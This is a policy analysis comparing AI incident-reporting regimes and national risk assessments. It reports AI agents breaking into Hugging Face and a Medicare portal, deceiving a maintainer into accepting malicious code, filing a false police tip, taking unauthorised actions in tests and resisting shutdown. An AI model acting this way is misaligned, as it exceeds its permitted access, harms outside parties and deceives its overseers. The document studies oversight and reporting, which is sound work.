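On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such hacks. Later that month OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until after it became law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the reporting duty to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

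OpenAI's wording would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health portal. It would probably not cover an agent that deceives people without breaking into anything, such as the one that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code in AISI's test. It would also not cover Anthropic's false police tip and visa applications.

Governor Gavin Newsom went further in September, when he asked state agencies how reporting rules could cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, would widen the list of reportable incidents and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also let the state order an emergency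 shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These changes need new legislation, and state lawmakers return on 7 December.

SB 53 already requires some reports even when no incident has occurred. Every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. These summaries can cover models the public doesn't know about. But the developers write the assessments themselves, and the reporting section of the law, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets only staff with a specific need to know see reports on internal use, so a planner in another department might never learn that a report exists.

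### What the US federal government can require

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents of this kind. But in autumn 2026 the Super Intelligence Force described reporting and fixing them as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. It named no penalty and no way to check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relayed an Axios story.

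The statement has no legal force of its own. A White House working group can't create an offence or a fine, and federal agencies can impose duties on companies only under powers that Congress has given them. A developer would not break the law simply by ignoring the Force, but its failure to report might violate a state law or a government contract.

The Commerce Department can reinstate its June export controls if Anthropic breaks its promise to report malicious activity. This makes the promise easier to enforce than anything the Force has announced, but the promise binds only Anthropic, and it covers people misusing the company's models more clearly than agents acting on their own.

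The White House had taken a lighter approach days before it created the Force. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord, agreeing to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The auditors' findings go to the company's own board, so officials might learn nothing from an audit unless the company decided to tell them.

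The Force's report is due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the group on 4 October. The Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Scott Kupor, its vice chair, said that developers must notify the government when problems arise and that the group was considering how officials could verify companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk. He mentioned outside audits and existing product liability law. A useful report would state which events developers must disclose, to whom and by when, because the Force's statement did not specify any of this.

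Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a more specific proposal in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which has not become law. It would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper. The department would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. In the most serious cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself without human help, the department would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs.

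Moran's bill would require both incident reports and capability reports. Developers would have to disclose if a model's weights were stolen or it tried to resist shutdown, and also if they discovered that it could help someone attack critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon. This would fill a gap left by Executive Order 14409, under which developers take part voluntarily and the government's benchmark covers only hacking. However, the best models of late 2026 can probably all help with some attack on infrastructure, so developers would file the same report for every new model unless the Commerce Department set the threshold carefully.

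Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) describes a Defense Department programme that a House subcommittee put into its draft of the 2027 defence bill in May. The programme would cover only AI that the department develops, buys or uses. A "covered AI incident" would include an event in which a system works outside its approved limits or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, so near misses would count. The programme would not be binding unless Congress passed a final bill that included it.

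Members of the armed forces, civilian staff and contractors could report incidents under the plan. Anyone who reported in good faith would not face a contract penalty "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley Rein, a law firm with contractor clients, points out that this may be less protection than contractors hoped for. If the report led officials to other evidence, they could still penalise the contractor for the incident itself.

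California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's, and developers can then choose to follow it instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it violates California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against the companies that opted into it, if California designated it.

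### The Medicare portal and the cost of late notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days later, in September.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. For at least six weeks afterwards, Australian officials had to judge the danger to their own systems without knowing that an agent had already been inside one of them. They lost the chance to secure that portal quickly, and an official deciding which government websites to check first would have had no particular reason to start with health data. Other agencies with similar portals also went without a warning.

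Evidence can also be lost during a delay, because many organisations keep detailed network logs for only a few weeks or months. If a portal's logs have been deleted by the time its owner hears of a breach, investigators must rely on the developer's account of what the agent did. That account may be honest but wrong, as Anthropic's was about its models' motives in July.

None of the developer duties in the table would clearly have brought Australia an earlier warning. California's law would have applied only if somebody had been hurt or the incident had fallen under the deception category. Reports under that law go to a state office, which may pass them to the US government but isn't instructed to contact foreign governments. The EU requires developers to report to European authorities. A country in Australia's position needs its own law requiring developers, wherever they are based, to notify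 it when one of their agents enters a system there.

Such a law would also need to say when the reporting period starts. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't examine its agents' records can leave an incident unreported for months without missing the deadline. New York's wording is a little better, because the period can begin once the developer knows enough to believe an incident has happened. Neither law sets a minimum for how hard a developer must look for incidents. OpenAI's proposal for California would, by requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for serious incidents.

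### A hospital break-in under each set of rules

To compare these rules, suppose a developer in San Francisco is testing an agent built on a model it already sells. The agent gets onto the internet, enters a hospital's network with a stolen password and copies patient records. The developer's staff find out the same evening, but the hospital hasn't noticed. The reporting deadlines run from when the staff found out.

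If that is all that happens, the developer probably has nothing to report under the California or New York laws, because nobody is hurt. In the EU, it might have to tell the AI Office within five days, the code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. That depends on whether the developer accepts that copying patient records broke a law protecting fundamental rights. In China, its duties would be unclear, since the agent has not produced illegal content for a user.

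Now suppose the agent also altered a medication list and a nurse gave a patient the wrong dose. The table shows whom the developer would have to notify, depending on where the hospital is and assuming New York's law is already in force.

| Rules | By day 1 | By day 3 | By day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Nobody | AI Office, but only if the hospital's work is seriously and irreversibly disrupted | AI Office |
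| California | Police or a public safety agency, if lives are still at risk | No one further | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Police or a public safety agency, if lives are still at risk | State's AI oversight office | No one further |
| China | No clear duty on the developer | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| US federal law now | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Moran's bill, if passed | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce Department by day 7, and congressional leaders in the gravest cases |

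Under the rules in the table, information goes to governments, and none of the rules clearly requires the developer to warn the organisation its agent has broken into, such as the hospital. The US agencies' October practices include such a warning, but following them is voluntary. A hospital has its own reporting duties, which start when it notices the breach. European hospitals then have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, while American ones can have up to 60 days to report to the federal health department. In China, a hospital would have to report a sufficiently serious incident within hours.

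The 24-hour rule is the most useful here for an emergency planner, but also the hardest to apply. The developer's staff would have to decide within a day whether patients were in danger at a hospital they knew nothing about. They could see from the logs that the agent had changed a list, but perhaps not that nurses used the list to give drugs. California lets developers amend a report later, so they have little reason to wait for clearer facts, though a company's lawyers might advise it. California could also tell developers in its guidance to treat any unauthorised access to a hospital as a risk to life.

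New York's office would learn of the injury up to 12 days before California's, but it would have less use for the information because it is part of a financial regulator, while California's office runs the state's disaster response. The best arrangement for a planner would be to have reports sent by New York's deadline to an office like California's.

California asks for an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer can supply these details quickly, which suits a first notice. But they leave out what a responder would ask first, including which systems the agent reached, whether it is still running and whom to call.

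### Regulator or confidential recipient

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They distinguished two main purposes: helping an industry learn from mistakes and holding companies responsible for harm. Few systems do both well, because a company that expects a fine will be less willing to describe its own errors.

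*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024) proposed a reporting system designed for learning. NIST would run a voluntary hub for reports from companies, researchers and the public, at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. Reporters could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and companies that let others see a redacted version of their report would get fuller access to everyone else's. The idea comes from aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots can admit mistakes to NASA more easily than to the FAA, which regulates airlines and could take away their licence.

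NIST looked like a natural choice to run a hub for confidential reports in 2024 because it sets standards and does not enforce them. It has looked less neutral since June 2026, when its parent, the Commerce Department, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A developer that found a similar weakness would wonder whether a confidential report to NIST would reach the officials who control exports. Congress could reduce that worry by forbidding the hub to share reports for enforcement, but officials would then have to ignore a danger they knew about or find separate evidence of it. The ban would need an exception for imminent serious harm, and developers would want that exception to be narrow.

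There is also a strong argument for having companies report to a body that can penalize them. There are many pilots, and many of their mistakes have witnesses, but only a few companies develop frontier models, and often nobody else can see what an agent did during a test. If such a company could report a break-in without consequences, it would have little reason to spend money preventing the next one. The people whose records an agent had copied would also get no remedy.

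California has tried to separate collecting incident reports from enforcement. Its emergency office receives the reports, and the Attorney General takes companies to court. The separation is incomplete because either office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents, CalMatters reported. After the lawsuit, other developers' lawyers will probably treat every future incident report as possible evidence.

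Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need more than one reporting system. For frontier AI, this could mean compulsory reports to an authority when an agent affects outsiders, and a protected channel for reporting near misses.

### Compulsory or voluntary reports

A voluntary system is quicker to set up and can attract fuller reports, because companies don't have to argue about whether an event meets a legal definition. It can also cover people whom lawmakers didn't think to include. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. One study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. But reporting a bird strike isn't embarrassing, whereas a developer that admits its agents attacked a third party risks lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps another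 export control order.

Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to stay silent about the incidents that governments most need to know about. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed containment failures. Meta and Google acknowledged theirs later. For a time, a company that had searched its records and published what it found looked worse than one that had done neither. A legal duty to report reduces that disadvantage because competitors have to report too.

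A legal duty to report works only if the penalty for ignoring it is large enough to matter. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. A large developer might lose more from the bad publicity of reporting an incident than from the fine for not reporting it. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover gives developers a much stronger reason to report.

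Fines also have no effect if no one finds out about a failure to report. California addresses this partly by protecting employees who report dangers and by letting members of the public submit reports. The November recommendations would extend the employee protections to contractors and former staff. This could improve compliance more than a larger fine would, because insiders are often the only people outside management who know that an incident occurred.

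### Narrow or broad triggers

SB 53 shows the weakness of a narrow trigger. If a law requires reports only after a death or injury, officials learn about a new kind of failure once it has already hurt someone, and they don't hear about near misses that could have helped them prepare. Supporters of the narrow approach can reply that California wanted a small number of important reports. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

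Broad reporting triggers can overwhelm the office that receives the reports. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in a single test, most of them by one agent. If a developer had to report each action separately, a small office could receive more reports in a few days than it could process. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which suggests they do not consider the present trigger adequate.

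A sensible rule would require a prompt report whenever an agent took uninstructed action against an outside person or system, regardless of how much harm followed. Developers could group related actions in one report. The rule would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the maintainer in AISI's test. Failures that stayed inside a developer's own network could go into a periodic summary, unless they showed that a model had escaped its monitoring. Some trivial events would still require a report, such as an agent posting an unwanted comment on a website, but a short form would limit the work involved.

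### Power to investigate

A report contains only what the developer knows and chooses to include. SB 53's section on incident reports requires the emergency office to review them but gives it no power to demand logs, question staff or test the model. The Attorney General can investigate suspected violations, but an investigation takes longer and puts the company on the defensive.

The alternative in 2026 was an investigation on the company's terms, as when OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examine the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could explain much of what the agents did, but not whether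 the company should have stopped them sooner, which was the more important question for a government planning how much to rely on developers' own monitoring.

Even with a wider invitation, the investigators would still depend on the company. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they will be asked back. Under the November recommendations, state officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them, and could revoke the licence of an auditor who was not independent enough.

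Developers have reasonable objections to compulsory access. Model weights and security records are valuable to thieves and foreign governments, and each additional copy gives them another target. Investigators could also interfere with engineers still trying to contain an agent. Investigators can manage both problems by working on the developer's premises and waiting until containment is complete, but the developer must preserve its records from the first day of the incident. Senator Markey's proposed federal board would keep investigation separate from regulation.

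### A 24-hour duty and the "national security case"

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a regime with a broad trigger and strong powers. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The argument breaks a general claim into smaller ones that can be tested against evidence. For example, the claim that a model poses no serious cyber threat might rest partly on the claim that it can't help a technically skilled person without security training find and exploit vulnerabilities.

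An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with access to the model and its documentation, and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

This definition avoids a problem with California's because it does not require harm to have occurred. If Anthropic had claimed in its case for Fable 5 that its filters would stop the model from writing exploit code, Amazon's finding would have been reportable as soon as Anthropic learned of it. Officials would have had the original claim, the evidence for it and the new finding together. Instead, in June they received a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and argued with Anthropic about what the finding meant.

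But the developer writes the case, so it influences what counts as an incident. A company that made precise claims would have to report more often, and so look less safe, than one that made a few modest claims. The agency would need the power to reject a weak case before release, which would bring the scheme close to licensing. People also constantly try to get around the safeguards of popular models. If each minor success weakened a claim, the agency would receive so many 24-hour notices that it might miss the important ones. Developers could avoid some of these notices by stating in advance how many failures they expect, so that only results outside that range would count.

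Ortega's proposal also applies only once a model is publicly released. Most of the agent incidents disclosed in 2026 happened in tests, often with safeguards off and sometimes with unreleased models. Ortega acknowledges that developers could in principle write such a case for models they use internally, and after the 2026 incidents this looks essential. In the invented hospital case, a federal agency would hear about the incident by the end of day 1 if the rule covered tests as well as public use. No existing law in the comparison guarantees that a government would know that soon.

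Ortega defends each part of the plan by comparison with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. He calls these sectors "security-critical" because their worst accidents could kill thousands of people within months. A 1975 estimate put early deaths from the worst nuclear reactor accident at 3,000. Writing in March 2025, Ortega did not think AI systems on the market posed such a threat, but he expected that they might within a few years.

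The experience of these industries also supports Ortega's view that reporting should include precursors and near misses. Each industry has clear criteria for what counts as an incident, and investigators use the reports to change how the whole industry works. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and the FAA then makes rules. Ortega would give both jobs to a single agency. That could speed up the response, but it would remove a useful check, because an agency that had approved a developer's security case would have an interest in finding that the case was sound.

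The comparison with nuclear and biological rules is weaker on scope. A nuclear regulator knows where every reactor is, and American rules on dangerous organisms apply to a published list. An AI agent can cause an incident on a network whose owner has never dealt with its developer, perhaps in another country. A duty on the operator alone works well for a power station because the operator is usually there when something goes wrong. With AI agents, the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did, so a reporting system also has to accept reports from victims and quickly put those victims in touch with the developer responsible.

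## Intelligence assessments and national risk registers

Intelligence analysts and risk assessors forecast harm by combining AI incident and capability reports with what they know about attackers and targets. Officials need this forecast, which the reports themselves don't contain, to decide whether AI risks deserve more money than flood defences.

### From capability to threat

A model that can break into a network is a threat only if someone wants to use it that way, can get hold of it and has whatever else the attack requires. A simple formula combines these conditions:

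expected successful attacks per year = attempts per year × share of attempts made with access to the model × chance that such an attempt succeeds

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 200 criminal groups each make one attempt a year, 10% of them have access to an AI model, and an attempt with the model succeeds 1% of the time. For simplicity, assume that groups without the model always fail. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average. If a new model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected number rises to 0.6 a year. If the developer then halves the share of groups with access, it falls to 0.3.

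| Invented case | Attempts a year with access | Chance of success | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one success in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 33% |
| New model | 20 | 3% | 0.6 | 70% |
| New model, access halved | 10 | 3% | 0.3 | 46% |

Even with access halved, the danger is half as large again as it was before the new model arrived.

The evidence for each term comes from a different source. Police and intelligence agencies know most about how many groups are trying. Developers know who has an account, but they can't see who is running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Capability tests provide only partial evidence for the last term. For example, an assessor could not use Mythos Preview's 30% success rate from AISI's first tests without adjusting it, because the simulated network had no defenders.

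The terms also affect one another. A better model may tempt groups that would not otherwise have tried, and the groups that get access first may be the most skilled. Defenders can use the same model to fix their systems, which lowers an attack's chance of success. Limits on access may not last long, because open-weight models are only months behind the best models.

The formula counts successful attacks without regard to how much damage each one does. British risk assessors score likelihood and damage separately.

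### How the UK scores national risks

The UK government ranks the most serious dangers to the country in a classified National Security Risk Assessment. It published the newest public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), on 14 July. The register has 95 entries, including pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and cyber attacks.

Each risk belongs to a government department, which estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Panels of scientific and technical experts, each with an independent chair, then review the estimate, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The department scores a "reasonable worst case", which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the reasonable worst case for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population develops symptoms.

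Both scores run from 1 to 5. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic cost and damage to essential services. The likelihood score has these bands, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026):

| Score | Chance of the reasonable worst case occurring |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
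| 1 | Less than 0.2% |

For accidents and natural hazards, the likelihood score measures the chance over five years. For malicious risks such as cyber attacks, it measures the chance over two years, because attackers' methods change faster than natural hazards do. A score of 4 therefore means roughly 2.5% to 13% a year for a cyber attack but only 1% to 6% a year for a flood, so a local planner who treats the two scores as equal will underestimate the likelihood of the attack.

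The top band is also too wide to show some important changes. In the invented example, the chance of at least one success in two years was 33% with the older model and 70% with the new one. Both would get a likelihood score of 5, although the expected number of attacks had tripled. Few entries reach that band, because a reasonable worst case is usually much rarer than an ordinary attack. But an assessor tracking how AI affects a common crime such as ransomware needs the underlying estimate as well as the score.

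### AI in the 2026 register

The UK government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens security or the economy, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 has a chapter on the use and capability of AI, alongside chapters on climate change and fraud. Departments must then show how each chronic risk affects the emergencies they are responsible for. According to the 2026 guide, AI can automate a cyber attack, make it faster and let less skilled people attempt one.

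Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in the register, including cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, and interference in the democratic process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported that all three cyber attacks have a 5–25% likelihood and a "moderate" impact, which allows for up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The magazine gave the official label for that likelihood as "highly unlikely", while the government's guide calls it "high". Both labels make sense, since a one-in-ten chance is small in everyday terms and large for a national disaster, but a busy reader could conclude that the risk is either low or high.

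Treating AI as part of other risks works well enough for misuse. If criminals use a model to shut down a water company, engineers still have to restore the supply and the council still has to hand out bottled water. This approach works less well for accidents, because responders may need the developer's help to stop an agent. The government also assesses accidents over five years because they usually change slowly, but the accidents AI agents cause could change a great deal in six months.

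An MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the security minister, Jarvis (2026), did not promise that it would, but pointed to the science and technology department's AI risk register, which does include them. That shows the government has thought about the problem, but hospitals and local emergency planners work from the national register. The July guide mentions no such scenario among the new entries. Unluckily, the government published the register one week before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

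### The US Annual Threat Assessment

US intelligence agencies send Congress a public assessment of threats every year, mostly looking one year ahead. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, uses information available up to 14 March. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed the Treasury in April, 24 days after that cutoff, so the year's main public statement of threats was too early to cover it.

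AI has its own section in the assessment, under technological challenges. Much of it concerns competition with China, which the agencies call the most capable US rival in AI. They also mention that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars, that it could assist with weapons design and hacking, and that people must keep control of it. But AI does not appear in the sections on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction. An official responsible for protecting a power grid would probably turn to the cyber section, which covers China, Russia and ransomware gangs but not how AI might change what they can do.

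Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) also notes that the assessment leaves out disinformation. By contrast, the British government added interference in democracy to its risk register four months later.

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, presented the assessment to senators on 18 March. In her *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she said AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats and would help both attackers and defenders work faster. Her one example was an extortion campaign of August 2025 in which criminals used an AI tool against governments, health services and religious institutions. Her description matches a case that Anthropic had made public that month, involving its Claude Code agent and at least 17 victims. If it was the same case, the most concrete evidence of AI misuse in her testimony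 came from a company's report on its own customers.

### What "likely" means

British and American analysts both use fixed phrases for probability, so that readers don't have to guess how sure they are. The two scales are close but not identical:

| UK phrase | UK range | Nearest US phrase | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
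| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The American assessment often uses phrases of likelihood about human adversaries, saying for example that foreign hackers will "almost certainly" continue their attacks. The AI section uses no such phrases. It describes what AI "has the potential to" do, which could mean a 5% chance or a 90% one. The agencies may have had too little evidence to estimate a probability, but planners can't rank a risk from that wording.

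The NCSC is stricter, and explained in its May 2025 assessment of AI and cyber threats that it applies the British scale to every judgement and prediction. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, so attacks would become more frequent and more intense. It updated its forecasts in November 2026 with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (NCSC, 2026), which covers the period to 2028.

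In its annual review, published at the same time, the NCSC judged AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but unlikely to change their basic goals (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). In terms of the formula, the agency expects AI to increase the number of attempts and reduce the resources each one requires, but it expects attackers to keep seeking money or secrets.

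The agency also expects that by 2028 criminals will likely have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by a technology trade association. On the British scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 55%. The risk register gives a cyber attack on a water company a probability of only 5–25%, but that figure is for a worst case in which the company loses control of its equipment and takes months to recover. The NCSC's forecast also covers much milder attacks, such as ransomware that locks a few office computers at one power company.

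The NCSC's observations by November were less dramatic than its forecasts. It received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks during the year, 80 of them nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, weak passwords or tricking people. None of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026).

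This is the best public evidence against the most alarming readings of the capability tests, because it comes from investigators of real attacks. But investigators may miss AI's part in an attack, since code written by a model can look much like code written by a person. Also, for most of the year the review covers, few criminals could use the strongest models. The review supports spending on basic defences now but provides little evidence about 2028.

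### What developers see of misuse

Developers can see what investigators can't because they have the prompts. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts used in Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported. The Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators had also used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks. Governments had to deny some of the resulting claims. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, which hardly anyone seems to have noticed.

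Planners can probably learn most from the contrast between the articles and the comments. Producing text in bulk achieved little, but the operators did better when they combined ChatGPT with older methods, such as using a front organisation and finding editors willing to print an unknown writer's work. An agency that wants to stop the next campaign may therefore learn more from checking who runs a new research centre than from trying to detect AI-written comments.

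Reports like this help with the first two terms of the formula because they show who is trying and which tools they have access to. They are much weaker evidence of whether the attempts succeed. OpenAI could see its users drafting an article but had to judge from outside whether anybody believed it. It also can't easily show how the campaign would have gone without ChatGPT, since Russian operatives were forging documents long before chatbots existed.

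As with agent incidents, the number of published cases depends on how hard developers look for them. Someone banned from ChatGPT can move to an open-weight model, where no company sees the prompts. A fall in reported cases could mean that safeguards are working or that the most capable users have left.

Governments could make better use of these reports by matching them with their own evidence. A developer has the account details and prompts from an operation, and an intelligence agency may know who paid for it. If officials received the account details quickly, they could look for the same people elsewhere, but a public report months later mostly helps them describe the problem.

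### Whether AI helps novices with biology

Misuse reports can't settle how dangerous AI is in biology, because there have been too few known attempts. The possible attempts that Anthropic disclosed in September don't show whether the scientists involved would have succeeded. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which untrained people attempt harmless tasks, some with AI and some without. The difference in performance between the groups is called uplift.

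The largest published laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. In summer 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. The participants attempted a series of practical tasks that together simulated difficult laboratory work. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

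The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On these results, a tripling like the one in the invented example is unlikely for those models, but a doubling is still possible.

A second study from about the same time, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), looks much more worrying. It tested novices on biology problems done at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Experts using only the internet also attempted four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Nearly 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

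The two results are compatible because a novice can get correct answers from AI and still fail in the laboratory for lack of practice. For planners, the laboratory trial is the better guide to a beginner's chance of success, because an attack needs physical work. The computer study matters more for people who have laboratory skills but lack specialist knowledge, though neither study tested this group. Both studies used models from 2025, and much stronger ones are now on sale, so the small effect in the laboratory trial is weak reassurance about a model released in late 2026.

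Planners have mostly responded by guarding the materials an attacker would need. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could open new routes to dangerous pathogens. It called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers. Both studies came out after the plan but support this approach, because if most novices fail at the physical work, controls on supplies can reduce the danger even when a model gives good advice. The plan also asked CAISI to test frontier models for biological risks.

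Developers have used uplift trials more directly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because its tests, which included uplift trials, could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a weapon. A government can't easily tighten safeguards against every danger it can't rule out, because there are too many of them across a whole risk register.

The published threat documents make little use of this evidence. The American assessment's section on weapons of mass destruction discusses advances in gene editing and synthetic biology but does not mention AI. In Britain, the Cabinet Office attributes its emphasis on biological security mainly to COVID-19. The government has committed about £1 billion to health protection and £1.83 billion to a network of biosecurity centres, Defence Online reported. Much of that money would be well spent whatever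 the uplift studies find, because laboratories that detect outbreaks early are useful whether the source is a market, a leak or an attack aided by a chatbot.

### The Pentagon's removal of weapons-testing reports

AI can also change what a government is willing to publish. On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website. The reports describe how well major weapons work and where they fall short. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

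The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered, unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. For example, one report might mention that a radar overheats and another that a certain ship carries that radar, and neither fact is secret alone. The worry predates AI because an analyst could always have connected the two, but reading 25 years of reports took time. A model can do it in minutes, and can add details from maintenance contracts and news stories. The Pentagon's reasoning is therefore plausible, and it would also apply to many other public records, such as dam inspection reports and hospital floor plans.

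Removing old reports offers limited protection, because foreign intelligence services had up to 25 years to copy them and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, has put an archive of them online (POGO (2026)). The main security gain comes from keeping future reports off the public website. But that deprives journalists, outside engineers and voters of one of their few sources on whether expensive weapons work. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that hiding malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths.

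Critics are also suspicious because the Pentagon had already cut the testing office from 126 staff to 30 and removed 90 programmes from its oversight, according to the Government Accountability Office. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the department defends the cuts as a saving, while critics expect costly mistakes. Outsiders will find it harder to tell who was right without public reports. Officials also briefly took the reports down after the September 2001 attacks, but still gave printed copies to news organisations.

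The public explanation describes what adversaries could do but gives no example of anyone doing it. The Pentagon could have tested the idea by giving a model the public reports and asking specialists whether its output contained anything an enemy would not already know. It could then have removed only the most revealing passages. Written up, the test would have given planners the kind of capability report they need, and the department could have shown it to Congress in private.

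The OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks*, an AI-written entry in an international database, classes the removal as an AI "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, even though nothing had gone wrong with an AI system. Anyone who measures danger by counting entries in such a database will therefore include officials' fears as well as near misses.

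### Risks without a precedent

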